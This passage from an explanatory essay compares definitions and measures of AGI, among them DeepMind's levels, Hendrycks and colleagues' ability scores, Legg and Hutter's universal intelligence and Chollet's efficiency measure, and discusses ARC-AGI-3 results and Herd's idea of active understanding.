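| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none yet |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | none yet |
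| 4: Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none yet |
| 5: Superhuman | better than everyone | AlphaFold | none yet |

"Levels of AGI" puts the language models of 2023 at level 1 because they wrote short essays and simple code competently but were much weaker at mathematics and factual accuracy. It matches OpenAI's definition to level 4 and many other definitions to level 2. It grades autonomy separately, from a tool that a person fully controls to an agent that acts alone. On this account, a company could build an AGI and use it only as a tool, whereas OpenAI's definition requires autonomy.

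Level 2 is harder to reach than it sounds, because the comparison is with adults who have the relevant skill. For translation from Finnish to Portuguese, the comparison is with people who can translate between the two languages. No person matches the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks, from translation to tax accounting to radiology, so a "Competent AGI" would have a wider range of skills than any human.

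Generality, by contrast, has only two columns in the framework by Morris and colleagues. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) instead uses a graded scale. One step on it is mastery of several domains that require different cognitive abilities, such as language, logic and creativity. The label "Emerging AGI" also causes confusion. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that the framework places current systems below any level of genuine AGI, but Morris and colleagues place them at "Emerging AGI", the first level of the general column.

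### Capabilities, not processes

Morris and colleagues propose six principles for defining AGI. The first is to focus on "Capabilities, not Processes", from which they conclude that an AGI need not think or understand in a human-like way, be conscious or have feelings. Under the other five, a definition should combine performance with generality, include the ability to learn new skills but not physical tasks, and count what a system could do even if nobody deploys it. It should also use tasks that people value and describe stages on the way to AGI as well as an endpoint.

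Their main reason, which comes from Turing, is that whether a machine can think is a separate question from what it can do, and what it can do is easier to measure and matters more for its effects on the world. They add that researchers have no agreed method for detecting consciousness, so a definition that required it would be impractical. Language models have also succeeded without learning as people do, which suggests that AGI doesn't require brain-like processes.

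These are good reasons to leave out consciousness but weaker reasons to leave out understanding, because explaining, predicting and handling new cases are behaviours an examiner can check. The framework itself brings back some of understanding by requiring metacognitive abilities, which concern a system's own thinking and learning. One of these is knowing when to ask for help, which includes judging in advance how well one would do a task. A mechanic who knows which parts of a gearbox she doesn't understand has that ability.

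How a system works is also evidence of how it will perform on untested tasks. The table of falling distances had no answer for times between its entries. Morris and colleagues partly accept this, writing in a footnote that research into how models work internally may make process-based measures possible, and that these may be relevant to future definitions. Their principle therefore rests partly on a judgement about the tools researchers had in 2023.

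They did not propose a benchmark, because they had not settled which tasks it should include or what share of them a system must pass. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that there is also no established procedure for changing the levels or the tests. The choice of benchmarks also remains tied to a laboratory that builds the systems being tested.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from Google DeepMind, proposes measuring ten faculties of cognition: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. Testers would give a system and a group of people the same private tasks for each faculty, under the same conditions, and have an independent party check the results. They would then report the percentage of people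 the system outperformed on each faculty, without combining the ten figures into one score.

Like the earlier paper, this one considers what a system accomplishes, not how. But it compares systems with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, so it sets the human level much lower. A system that translated Finnish into Portuguese better than 40% of translators would fall short of the earlier paper's "Competent" level at that task, although it would beat nearly everyone in a representative sample.

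### Ten abilities worth 10% each

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in both the range of its cognitive abilities and its skill at each. They use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence to turn this definition into a score. Gary Marcus, one of the 33 authors, also co-wrote the sceptical letter to Nature about rumours of AGI's arrival.

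Psychologists built this theory by giving many tests to large numbers of people and looking for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. Each group points to a broad ability, such as working memory. The broad abilities are also correlated with each other, which is the evidence for a general factor above them. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted ten abilities from the theory and gave each 10% of the total score.

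| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Where GPT-5 lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | current affairs and popular culture |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | nowhere |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | nowhere |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | finding patterns, working out unstated rules |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | mainly sounds and images |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | everywhere |
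| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | mainly invented facts |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | mainly visual reasoning and recognition |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | mainly rhythm, music and speech sounds |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | everything except reading, writing and arithmetic |
| Total | 27% | 57% | |

The tests are descriptions of tasks with examples, and anyone can grade a system on them by hand. In one reasoning test, the system sorts cards by an unstated rule and learns only whether each choice was right. In one test of memory storage, a user asks the system to summarise the ending of a novel draft they showed it the day before. Full marks require mastering everything on the list. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish this from merely having a college degree, so many graduates would presumably score below 100%.

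Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, attributed much of the shortfall to perception. On Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of completing patterns of shapes, leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher when they received the puzzles as text than as pictures. The models could often find the pattern when they had a reliable description of the puzzle. Khoja and Hiscott expected ordinary engineering to fix most of the gaps, but thought that long-term memory storage would need a breakthrough. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a public model would score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note on the essay, he wrote that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast.

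Models released in 2026 seem to have no official scores. In August 2026 the website that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain for the definition still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Todd expected GPT-5.4 to do better in a harness, especially on memory, but doubted that it would reach 100%. The 57% score belongs to a model from August 2025, so it is weak evidence about current models.

A new score would also depend on what counts as memory. An agent whose harness stores notes can look up yesterday's draft and summarise it. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions", and warn that using one ability to make up for the lack of another creates a brittle illusion of generality. Their main example is a model that keeps weeks of material in its working memory, an approach that takes a lot of computation and eventually fails.

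Burnell and colleagues would instead test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people will use. They admit this is a little like concluding that a person has become more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Hendrycks and colleagues do care how a system gets its results where tools are concerned, so not every task-based definition ignores processes.

### How should the scores be combined?

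A system that scores 100% on nine abilities and zero on the tenth averages 90%, which sounds close to AGI. If the missing ability is memory storage, the system forgets each conversation when it ends and can't learn a job over several weeks. Hendrycks and colleagues give this example themselves, and recommend publishing the ten separate scores along with the total.

A geometric mean treats the same system very differently. One multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result zero. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, places both methods in one family of averages. For scores s₁ to sₙ, the average with exponent p is

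M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ)/n)^(1/p).

When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and when p is −1 it is the harmonic mean, which penalises weak scores even more. If the tenth ability is at 10% instead of zero, the three averages are 91%, 79% and 53%.

Fourati proposes taking the mean of M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1. On this measure, GPT-4 drops from 27% to 7% and GPT-5 from 58% to 24%. (Hendrycks and colleagues now give 57% as the starting figure for GPT-5.) He argues that general intelligence requires adequate competence in every essential ability, because the weakest part of a complex system limits what the whole system can do.

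Some of these numbers depend on how Fourati handles zeros. Fourati replaces each zero with a floor of one millionth, because the formulas don't work at zero. With this floor, the system with nine perfect scores has a geometric mean of 25% instead of zero, and it scores about 38% on Fourati's combined measure. GPT-5's geometric mean is 16%, but it would be about 31% with a floor of one thousandth, and no fact about GPT-5 is a reason to prefer either floor.

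Fourati also notes that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, where two versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. This is weak support for the formula, since any sufficiently strict one would also have brought the score closer.

The geometric mean also depends on how the tests are grouped into abilities. GPT-5 scored zero at working out unstated rules, but this counts for only 1% of the total and is part of a reasoning score of 7 out of 10. If it were a separate ability, it would pull the geometric mean towards zero. An ordinary average does not depend on the grouping, as long as each test keeps its weight.

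People with disabilities can lack a supposedly essential ability and still have general intelligence. Someone blind from birth would score close to zero for visual processing, so the geometric mean of their scores would also be near zero, which is absurd as a measure of their intelligence. Memory is a harder case. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could hardly form any new lasting memories. He still scored above average on IQ tests, but he needed other people to look after him for the rest of his life. A zero for memory should therefore matter more to an employer deciding whether a system can work alone than to a psychologist measuring its reasoning.

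A minimum score for each ability would suit the employer better than any average. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes a similar rule, in which a system reaches a given level only if its worst result in each family of tests, such as reasoning or memory, passes a threshold. Someone still has to choose the thresholds, but everyone can see what they are, whereas a system with a total score of 90% might have scored zero on one ability without the total showing it.

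### No list is complete

Morris and colleagues accept that nobody can list every task a general intelligence could do, so they want a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks. Testers can show that a system has not reached a level by finding tasks that people can typically do but the system can't. Any conclusion that a system has reached a level is always provisional, but if it passes nearly every task, including the new ones, its remaining failures may be too unusual to matter in practice.

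This objection is harder to answer with a fixed list. Todd guesses that even a score of 100% on Hendrycks and colleagues' list wouldn't be enough for AGI, because some missing abilities are hard to write tests for. Burnell and colleagues say that existing efforts, including that one, don't cover the full breadth of human cognition. The two groups' lists of ten are also quite different. Three of Hendrycks and colleagues' abilities concern memory, so memory makes up 30% of the score. Burnell and colleagues list one faculty for memory and another for learning, and they count attention and metacognition as separate faculties.

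Psychologists can test people with a short list of tasks because human abilities are correlated. A person who is good at calculus can almost certainly remember what happened yesterday, so there is no need to test for it. GPT-5 scored full marks for mathematics and zero for storing memories. For a machine like that, success on the listed tasks is much weaker evidence about tasks that aren't on the list. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* describes it as surprising that the debate about general intelligence in machines has largely ignored what psychologists mean by the term.

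### "Human level" depends on the sample

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) argues that a claim to have built AGI has no definite meaning until someone states which tasks count, how often each kind comes up, how to measure success and what resources the system may use. Suppose a system succeeds at 98% of hour-long tasks but only 40% of month-long projects, while a person succeeds at 80% and 95%. If nine tasks in ten are short, the system succeeds at about 92% overall and the person at about 82%. If half are short, the system succeeds at 69% and the person at about 88%. The same system can therefore be above or below the human level, depending on the mix of tasks.

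Resources can also change the result. A reader of Todd's essay pointed out that a mathematician can do far more with a pencil than without one, and even more with the right software.

Majumdar also argues that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can turn a system that meets the definition into one that doesn't. Suppose the pass mark is 95%, and a system always fails one kind of task and succeeds at everything else. The system passes with 95% if that kind makes up 5% of the sample, but fails with 94.9% if it makes up 5.1%. This sensitivity is a good reason to distrust a sharp label but not the underlying scores, because when scores lie between 0 and 1, a small change in the mix can change the average only slightly.

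He also argues that no computable procedure could certify AGI correctly in every case. Examiners can't certify people without error either, so this limit matters less than it seems to.

### A bundle of narrow skills

Another objection is that a system could do every task on a list without being general. Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, argues that making models larger only produces "broader narrow intelligence", which covers more tasks but still depends heavily on people to adapt it to each one. Kriuk also objects that a language model can't turn itself into a different kind of program when a problem calls for one. This requirement seems too strict, since people don't rebuild their brains for each problem either.

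Ten specialised programs could be joined by a switchboard that sends each test to the right one. If each program gets full marks for its own ability, the bundle could score 100%, even if it can't use one program's information to help another. Several of Hendrycks and colleagues' tests partly guard against this by combining abilities. Answering questions about a film, for example, requires a system to see, hear and remember what happened. Burnell and colleagues include problem solving and social cognition for a similar reason, and they point out that the human brain also has specialised parts. A system made of parts can therefore be general if the parts work together on tasks that its designers didn't foresee, and so couldn't have prepared for with something like Block's look-up table.

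### The case for observable criteria

Defenders of these definitions reply that a criterion is useful only if someone can check it. Meredith Ringel Morris, lead author of the levels framework, told Scientific American that people appreciate it as "a very practical, empirical definition". An agreed test lets people compare forecasts and find out who was wrong. Khoja and Hiscott make a similar case for their score. If a definition required an inner quality that nobody could detect, people couldn't settle disputes over those forecasts.

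This reply is a good argument against requiring consciousness, or understanding in Searle's sense. It doesn't justify leaving out understanding in the sense of grasping how things depend on one another, because an examiner can test that with what-if questions like those about the house fire. Grading the answers would take more care than grading a multiple-choice exam, but no more than judging whether a system had outperformed a lawyer or a manager, which OpenAI's definition already requires.

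## How do definitions based on learning draw the line?

Some AI researchers define intelligence by how well a system handles tasks that are new to it, because a list of tasks covers only what its writers thought of, and developers can prepare a system for anything on it. Their position lies between the two sides of the dispute over AGI. Like those who define AGI by task breadth, they judge a system by its behaviour, but they give little credit for abilities it already has.

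### A sum over all environments

Shane Legg, who had suggested the name "artificial general intelligence" a few years earlier, also helped write the best-known mathematical definition of intelligence. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) reduces experts' informal definitions to one idea, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and expresses it as a formula.

In their framework, an agent can be a person, an animal or a program, and an environment is whatever the agent acts on, such as a game of chess. At each step the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number, and the agent responds with an action. Nobody tells the agent the rules or the goal. It has to work them out from the rewards, as a rat in a maze does from the food. The agent's universal intelligence is

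Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

- π is the agent.
- μ is one environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in μ. The definition admits only environments where this total can't exceed 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
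- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the sum. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's score.

Suppose there were only two environments. In one, the agent earns a reward whenever it switches between "up" and "down", and the shortest description takes 5 bits. The other is chess, whose shortest description takes 12 bits. (Real descriptions would be longer.) The weights are 2⁻⁵, or 1/32, and 2⁻¹², or 1/4,096. A chess machine that wins every game but never learns to switch scores 0/32 + 1/4,096, or about 0.0002. A simple learner that soon discovers the switching rule but loses every game of chess might score 0.9/32 + 0/4,096, or about 0.028, over 100 times as much. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue below a program that only keeps a table of which actions earned rewards after which observations.

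Simple environments get more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Most people asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. A more complicated formula, 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48, also fits the first four numbers, but it gives 58 as the fifth. An agent in a strange environment faces the same kind of choice, and the weighting gives higher scores to agents that try simple explanations first.

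*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to relate intelligence to performance across many environments, but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. Legg and Hutter describe a case where following the razor gets a player killed. A man lays out twenty $10 notes and asks about each in turn, "Yes or no?" Each "yes" wins the player the note until the thirteenth, when the man pulls out a gun and shoots. Legg and Hutter reply that "yes" was still the intelligent answer, given what the player knew. That seems right, but it supports the weights only if simple patterns usually continue, which is an assumption about the world and not obviously part of what "intelligence" means.

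### Why nobody can compute the score

To find K for an environment, a tester has to be sure that no program shorter than the one they have found describes it. They would have to run every shorter program to see what it produces, but some programs run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which ones will stop. A tester who finds a 300-bit program therefore knows that K is at most 300, but may never know whether a 200-bit program would do. The sum also has infinitely many terms, so a tester could not add them all up one by one.

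Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the measure "only asymptotically computable", which means that estimates can approach the true score, but no one can tell how close they are. A practical test would have to sample environments. One test derived from the idea, the Anytime Universal Intelligence Test, generates interactive environments automatically and can test both fast and slow agents. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) includes it in a survey of proposed tests, none of which is generally accepted.

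Legg and Hutter's definition cannot be computed, and they defend it by comparing it with the definition of a random sequence. No finite set of checks can prove that a sequence has no pattern. But if mathematicians defined "random" as passing ten particular checks, someone could build a patterned sequence that passed all ten. The same argument counts against defining AGI by a fixed list of tasks, and it is a good reason to keep a definition separate from its tests.

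The weights are a more serious problem for using the formula to define AGI. If the shortest description of chess takes 1,000 bits, its weight is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰¹. Learning chess would then change an agent's score only around the 300th decimal place, and learning medicine would presumably change it even less. Most of the score comes from games too simple to interest people. Legg and Hutter wonder whether people would score much higher than some existing learning programs, since much of the brain is specialised for the human senses. The formula can't mark the human level because it might not separate people from simple programs.

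### Skill for the amount of learning

François Chollet, the AI researcher who designed the ARC-AGI benchmarks, wanted a measure tied to human tasks. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he points out that developers can "buy" skill with data. For example, a program could store millions of situations from a video game, each with a good action, and in any new situation copy the action from the most similar stored one. This program resembles Block's look-up table, but it could feasibly be built. With enough data it would play well, but the added data wouldn't make it any better at learning a different game.

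Legg and Hutter say they wouldn't care whether an agent succeeded through a clever algorithm or a gigantic table. Chollet does care, because he defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill. In outline, each task contributes

(skill × generalisation difficulty) ÷ (prior knowledge + experience).

Suppose two systems learn to recognise a rare bird with 90% accuracy. The first needs 10 labelled photographs and the second needs 10,000. If both started with relevant knowledge worth 20 photographs, the formula's denominator is 30 for the first and 10,020 for the second, so the first is 334 times as efficient. But if the first system's makers had built in knowledge worth 10,010 photographs, the two denominators would be equal. The first system would then need fewer photographs only because it, or someone else, had done the learning earlier.

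Generalisation difficulty measures how far the simplest solution that works in training falls short in new situations. Chollet illustrates it with points on a line. A learner sees that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true", and the simplest rule is that positive numbers are true. That rule fails on −0.1, which is also true. A learner that kept both examples and used the label of the nearer one would have answered correctly, because −0.1 is closer to 0.15 than to −0.75. If the simplest rule from training always works later, the task has no generalisation difficulty and adds nothing to the score.

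In the full formula, experience is the amount of relevant and new information a system receives, so counting photographs is a simplification. A system that has learned everything useful after ten lessons isn't penalised for sitting through ninety more. Irrelevant knowledge barely lowers the score either, such as a million pages of Roman history read by a system that is learning to recognise birds. Chollet's full definitions use the same notion of shortest programs as Legg and Hutter's, so nobody can compute his score exactly. He offers his definition as a useful guide for building tests and says it isn't the one true definition of intelligence.

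Chollet also denies that human intelligence is general in any absolute sense. People are good at finding a short route through a handful of points on a map, but when researchers asked them to find the longest route, people did worse than a very simple rule. Chollet compares general intelligence to physical fitness. A fit person can run, swim and climb, though no human body is suited to the surface of Venus. He therefore thinks any measure of intelligence has to specify a range of tasks, and that the sensible range for now is what people can learn. This makes his definition more useful for AGI than universal intelligence, but it also brings back the problem of choosing the tasks.

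*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is one sign of it. This is probably right, because a retired judge who now learns slowly may still reason about a case better than a clever first-year student.

### Games without instructions

Chollet's first benchmark, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles made of coloured grids. The test-taker sees about three pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles require only knowledge that people are thought to have from birth or soon after, for example, that objects persist and that some things pursue goals.

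It became possible to practise even for these puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, reports in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's private code for colours, in which 3 means green and 6 means magenta, without being told about the code or the benchmark. The foundation infers that the model's training data included many similar puzzles. A system could also generate millions of such puzzles, solve them and train on the solutions, which would leave it little to work out during the test.

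The third version, released in March 2026, uses interactive games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions, and has to explore, notice what each action does, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. Each game has several levels. The first is easy, and later ones combine rules introduced in earlier ones. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, and kept most of the games private.

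A player could finish levels by trying everything. Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025) did roughly this in *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*, using a program that mapped the screens it had reached and searched systematically for new ones. The program did no learning, but it solved a median of 30 of the 52 levels in a preview of the benchmark, far more than the leading language models of the time. Finishing a level is therefore weak evidence that a system has worked out how the game behaves.

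The scoring deals with this by counting moves. On each level, the system's efficiency is the number of moves in the human baseline divided by the number the system made, and the score is the square of that efficiency. If the baseline is 10 moves, a system that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Only actions in the game count as moves, so thinking doesn't lower the score.

The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, but a game qualified if at least two of the ten people who tried it finished it, so the figure doesn't show how well a typical person does. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from gameplay logs that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

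### Astra's two scores

When ARC-AGI-3 was released, the best model scored 0.5%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with a second one, called the Provider Adapter. With the Provider Adapter, Astra also used fewer moves on 96% of levels than the median person who completed them, and about half as many on average. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with a provider adapter by December.

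The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses the history when it gets too long.

The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, is only partly right. A person who forgot everything after each move except what was on a notepad would play worse than usual, but nobody would say that her ordinary memory had been playing the game for her. Similarly, the Provider Adapter contains no information about the games and returns only what the model itself has worked out.

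An older model's results show that memory alone doesn't produce such scores. In July, OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol with the same two kinds of help on the public games, which are easier. Its score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, still far below Astra's. The harness ARC Prize then used for its official scores discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time.

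Astra's results also suggest that memory was the main obstacle in the standard harness. Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% there, depending on OpenAI's reasoning setting. With the Provider Adapter, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting, including the one with no reasoning.

A harness deserves the credit for a score when it supplies knowledge of the game. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a harness that researchers built after studying a few of the public games. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game, but on another the model scored 0% with or without it. People had worked out part of the solution and written it into the harness. Chollet draws a similar line. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he rules out harnesses custom-made for the benchmark but accepts general settings that every customer can use.

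It is therefore fair to credit the 99.9% to Astra together with its memory, a setup that is also closer to what customers use. The 62.7% is a narrower measure of how well Astra plays when it has to decide what to write down. The 99.9% is more useful to an employer who wants to know how quickly a system will pick up a new procedure, and the 62.7% to someone comparing models from different companies under identical conditions.

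### Is a perfect score AGI?

The ARC Prize Foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra has passed the human baseline on the foundation's measure of efficiency, but the foundation says this is not proof of AGI, and that it gave the same warning when it launched the benchmark. The definition covers far more than learning the benchmark's small grid games, which have the fixed rules and definite endings that many human skills lack, such as running a business or raising a child. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* similarly warns that the whole approach risks measuring aptitude for one class of puzzle.

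Astra's score counts moves within a game but not any practice on similar games during training, which Chollet's formula would count against it. Concern about such practice first arose with Anthropic's Opus 5, which scored 30.2% in the summer. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes its results on Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a conventional puzzle before making a move, but it did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on the genre, though the results can't show what data Anthropic used. Nobody seems to have published a comparable check on Astra. The private games differ from the public ones, which limits how much practice could help, but a 99.9% score alone can't show whether a system has a general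 ability to learn or only an ability to learn this kind of game.

The foundation intends to keep making new benchmarks as models master the old ones, and calls the gap it measures a moving target. As long as the definition stays the same and each new test covers skills that ordinary people can learn, it would be unfair to accuse the foundation of changing the criteria whenever a machine meets them, which is one of Gilestro's signs of the mimicry trap. If the designers eventually can't find a skill that ordinary people learn faster than machines, they will have to say, by their own definition, that AGI has arrived.

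### Does it matter how much a system had to read?

Joscha Bach, one of the early researchers on AGI, thinks current systems learn far too inefficiently. He told Musser in September 2026 that a truly intelligent system shouldn't have to train on the whole internet or use so much computing power to answer a simple question. It would be more compact than a person, would have read far less, and would still learn and reason better.

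The usual evidence for this complaint is a comparison with people. *The sample efficiency black hole* notes that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. Even counting some 16 years of earlier experience with moving objects, the teenager needs at least 1,000 times less data than Waymo's and Tesla's self-driving cars. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* objects to counting only the hours of driving, because a new driver is adjusting abilities built up over nearly two decades. Including those 16 years adds over 90,000 waking hours, but a gap remains if the 1,000-fold estimate is right.

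Some people add that evolution did much of the training before the teenager was born. *The sample efficiency black hole* replies that the human genome holds about 3 gigabytes, of which only 1 or 2% codes for proteins, while a leading model takes up terabytes. The genome therefore can't contain anything like a trained model. This is a good reply to the claim that people inherit detailed knowledge, but a weaker one to the claim that they inherit good ways of learning, because a few short rules, such as "expect objects to persist", take up little space and could greatly reduce the number of examples a learner needs.

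Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks had already answered this kind of complaint in their Nature article by pointing out that a chess master who learned slowly is no weaker for it. Johnson reports their broader view that efficiency may result from general intelligence but that efficiency does not define it.

The speed of learning matters whenever a task is new or examples are scarce. Someone choosing a chess player for tomorrow's match has no reason to ask how long each candidate took to learn the game. But if the organisers announce tonight that the knights will move differently, and the only known difference between two candidates is how quickly they learned, the faster learner is the better bet. Examples are scarce when a doctor has to treat a disease with only thirty recorded cases, and more computing power can't add to that number.

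Bach and his opponents are also talking about different stages of learning. Training a language model takes more text than anyone could read in many lifetimes, but the trained model can pick up a new game in fewer moves than most people. Both can be true of Astra. Its training counts against it if we judge the whole process that produced it, but an employer who uses the finished system will see only how fast it learns. Chollet's formula partly supports Bach, since it penalizes a system for relevant training but not for the amount it has read.

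Computing power is a separate cost, and humans still have a large advantage there. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. The price difference is a reason to hire a person, but it is poor evidence about whether the system is intelligent, because prices can fall without any change in what the system can do.

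### Is efficient learning the same as understanding?

Understanding a subject includes being able to handle new cases, so a measure of learning is a better test of it than a list of existing skills. Legg and Hutter go further in their reply to Searle's Chinese room, arguing that if understanding makes no difference to an agent's performance, it has no practical importance. If it does make a difference, their measure already captures it, because it covers performance in every environment. The second half of this argument shows only that understanding would raise the score. Other things, such as a huge memory, would raise it too, so one can't tell from the score how much understanding contributed.

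Efficient learning can occur with very little understanding. A rat that falls ill once after eating an unfamiliar food will often avoid that food from then on. It does so even when the food was harmless and an experimenter caused the illness with an injection, so it has learned very fast without understanding what made it ill.

Understanding can also survive when the ability to learn is mostly gone. Brain surgery left Henry Molaison hardly able to form new lasting memories, but it didn't stop him from understanding what he had understood before. Someone who takes ten years to see why a proof works may understand it as well as someone who saw it in an afternoon. Learning efficiency describes how a system gains skill, and understanding is one possible result.

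Understanding and efficient learning usually go together because someone who sees how the parts of a game depend on one another can rule out most moves without trying them. When a system learns many unrelated games quickly, understanding becomes a more likely explanation than a series of lucky tricks. ARC Prize found that once a model works out a game's mechanics, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected models to need many more moves than people even when they succeeded.

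Astra's notes are better evidence of understanding than its score. It invented a compact notation for the objects in each game, their positions and the order in which to change them. In another harness, which let it write and run programs, it built a model of a maze with guards and moving patrols, then wrote a program to check its predictions against what happened. That is evidence of a world model, at least of the maze. The benchmark doesn't score any of this, and it has no questions about what would have happened if, for example, a guard had turned the other way.

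## What would AGI mean if the line were drawn at active understanding?

When Astra built a model of a maze and wrote a program to check the model's predictions, it was doing roughly what Seth Herd means by understanding. Herd, an AI safety researcher with a background in computational cognitive neuroscience, argues in *Sapience, understanding, and "AGI"* (2023) that understanding is primarily something people do. Someone who wants to understand a tap, for example, might picture how moving the handle lets the water through, then check whether the picture fits what the tap does.

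Herd argued that "AGI" had come to cover machines with and without this ability. He wanted a separate name for those that have it, because he expected them to be far more dangerous.

### Testing an idea of a platypus

Herd's main example is a person who has just heard of the platypus and wonders whether they understand what it is. The process goes roughly like this:

1. The person has a reason for asking, such as curiosity or a plan to hunt the animal. The reason determines how much understanding is enough.
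2. They imagine the animal doing something. If they know about its webbed feet, they might guess that it swims.
3. The attempt exposes gaps. They may not know whether the animal is extinct, or whether it is huge or small.
4. They look for things that don't fit. If they have guessed that it is huge, it is odd that they never heard of a giant venomous swimming animal. It is also odd that something with fur lays eggs.
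5. They ask questions or change an assumption, and then try again.

This process quickly corrects the wrong guess about size. The eggs are a harder case because they seem not to fit, yet the platypus does lay them. George Shaw of the British Museum described a specimen in 1799 and admitted that he suspected a hoax. Naturalists argued about the eggs until 1884, when William Caldwell went to Australia and found a female that had laid one egg and was about to lay another. They could see from the conflict that one of their beliefs was wrong, but they couldn't tell which one until somebody went to look.

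Herd's claim that understanding is mainly a process is too strong, because a metallurgist still understands copper while she is asleep. Active understanding is better described as a way of gaining and checking understanding. Herd partly allows for this when he says that language models use concepts remarkably well without any such process, and that there are probably other routes to an adequate grasp of a subject. A line drawn at active understanding would therefore show which machines can find and repair the gaps in their own understanding without people's help, rather than which machines understand.

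### From checking ideas to teaching oneself

Herd next argues that the process works on any subject, because checking whether an idea fits with everything else one knows is much the same for animals, contracts and engines. A system that can do this could therefore also examine its own thinking and situation, which would give it self-awareness and awareness of its context.

This is plausible as a claim about what such a system could learn, but being able to learn something doesn't guarantee knowing it. The people in Keil's research who were wrong about how pedals drive a bicycle could presumably have checked their ideas, but hadn't. A system also needs evidence about itself, just as people can't discover how their own visual cortex works only by thinking about it. Language models have an advantage here because their training text contains a great deal about language models.

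The process is also goal-directed, and Herd infers that understanding brings agency. Checking an idea takes effort, so a system needs a reason to start and a standard for stopping. He claims agency only "in the functional sense" of pursuing better understanding. This agency is modest, because the goal of finding out whether platypuses swim ends with the answer. It doesn't include wanting anything else, such as to stay switched on.

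His boldest claim is that a system with this ability could teach itself to do anything, including think better. He distinguishes this from a system redesigning its own software or hardware. Since the abilities support one another, he expects a jump in what AI can do when they arrive together. He suspects that something similar took *Homo sapiens* far beyond its immediate ancestors.

The evolutionary comparison is weak evidence for a jump. Nobody can observe how earlier species thought, and language or larger social groups might explain the difference instead. Our species is about 300,000 years old, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago. If active understanding arrived with the species, most of its effects took a very long time to appear. They might appear sooner with AI, because developers can copy what one system learns to many others.

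### A name for the dangerous kind

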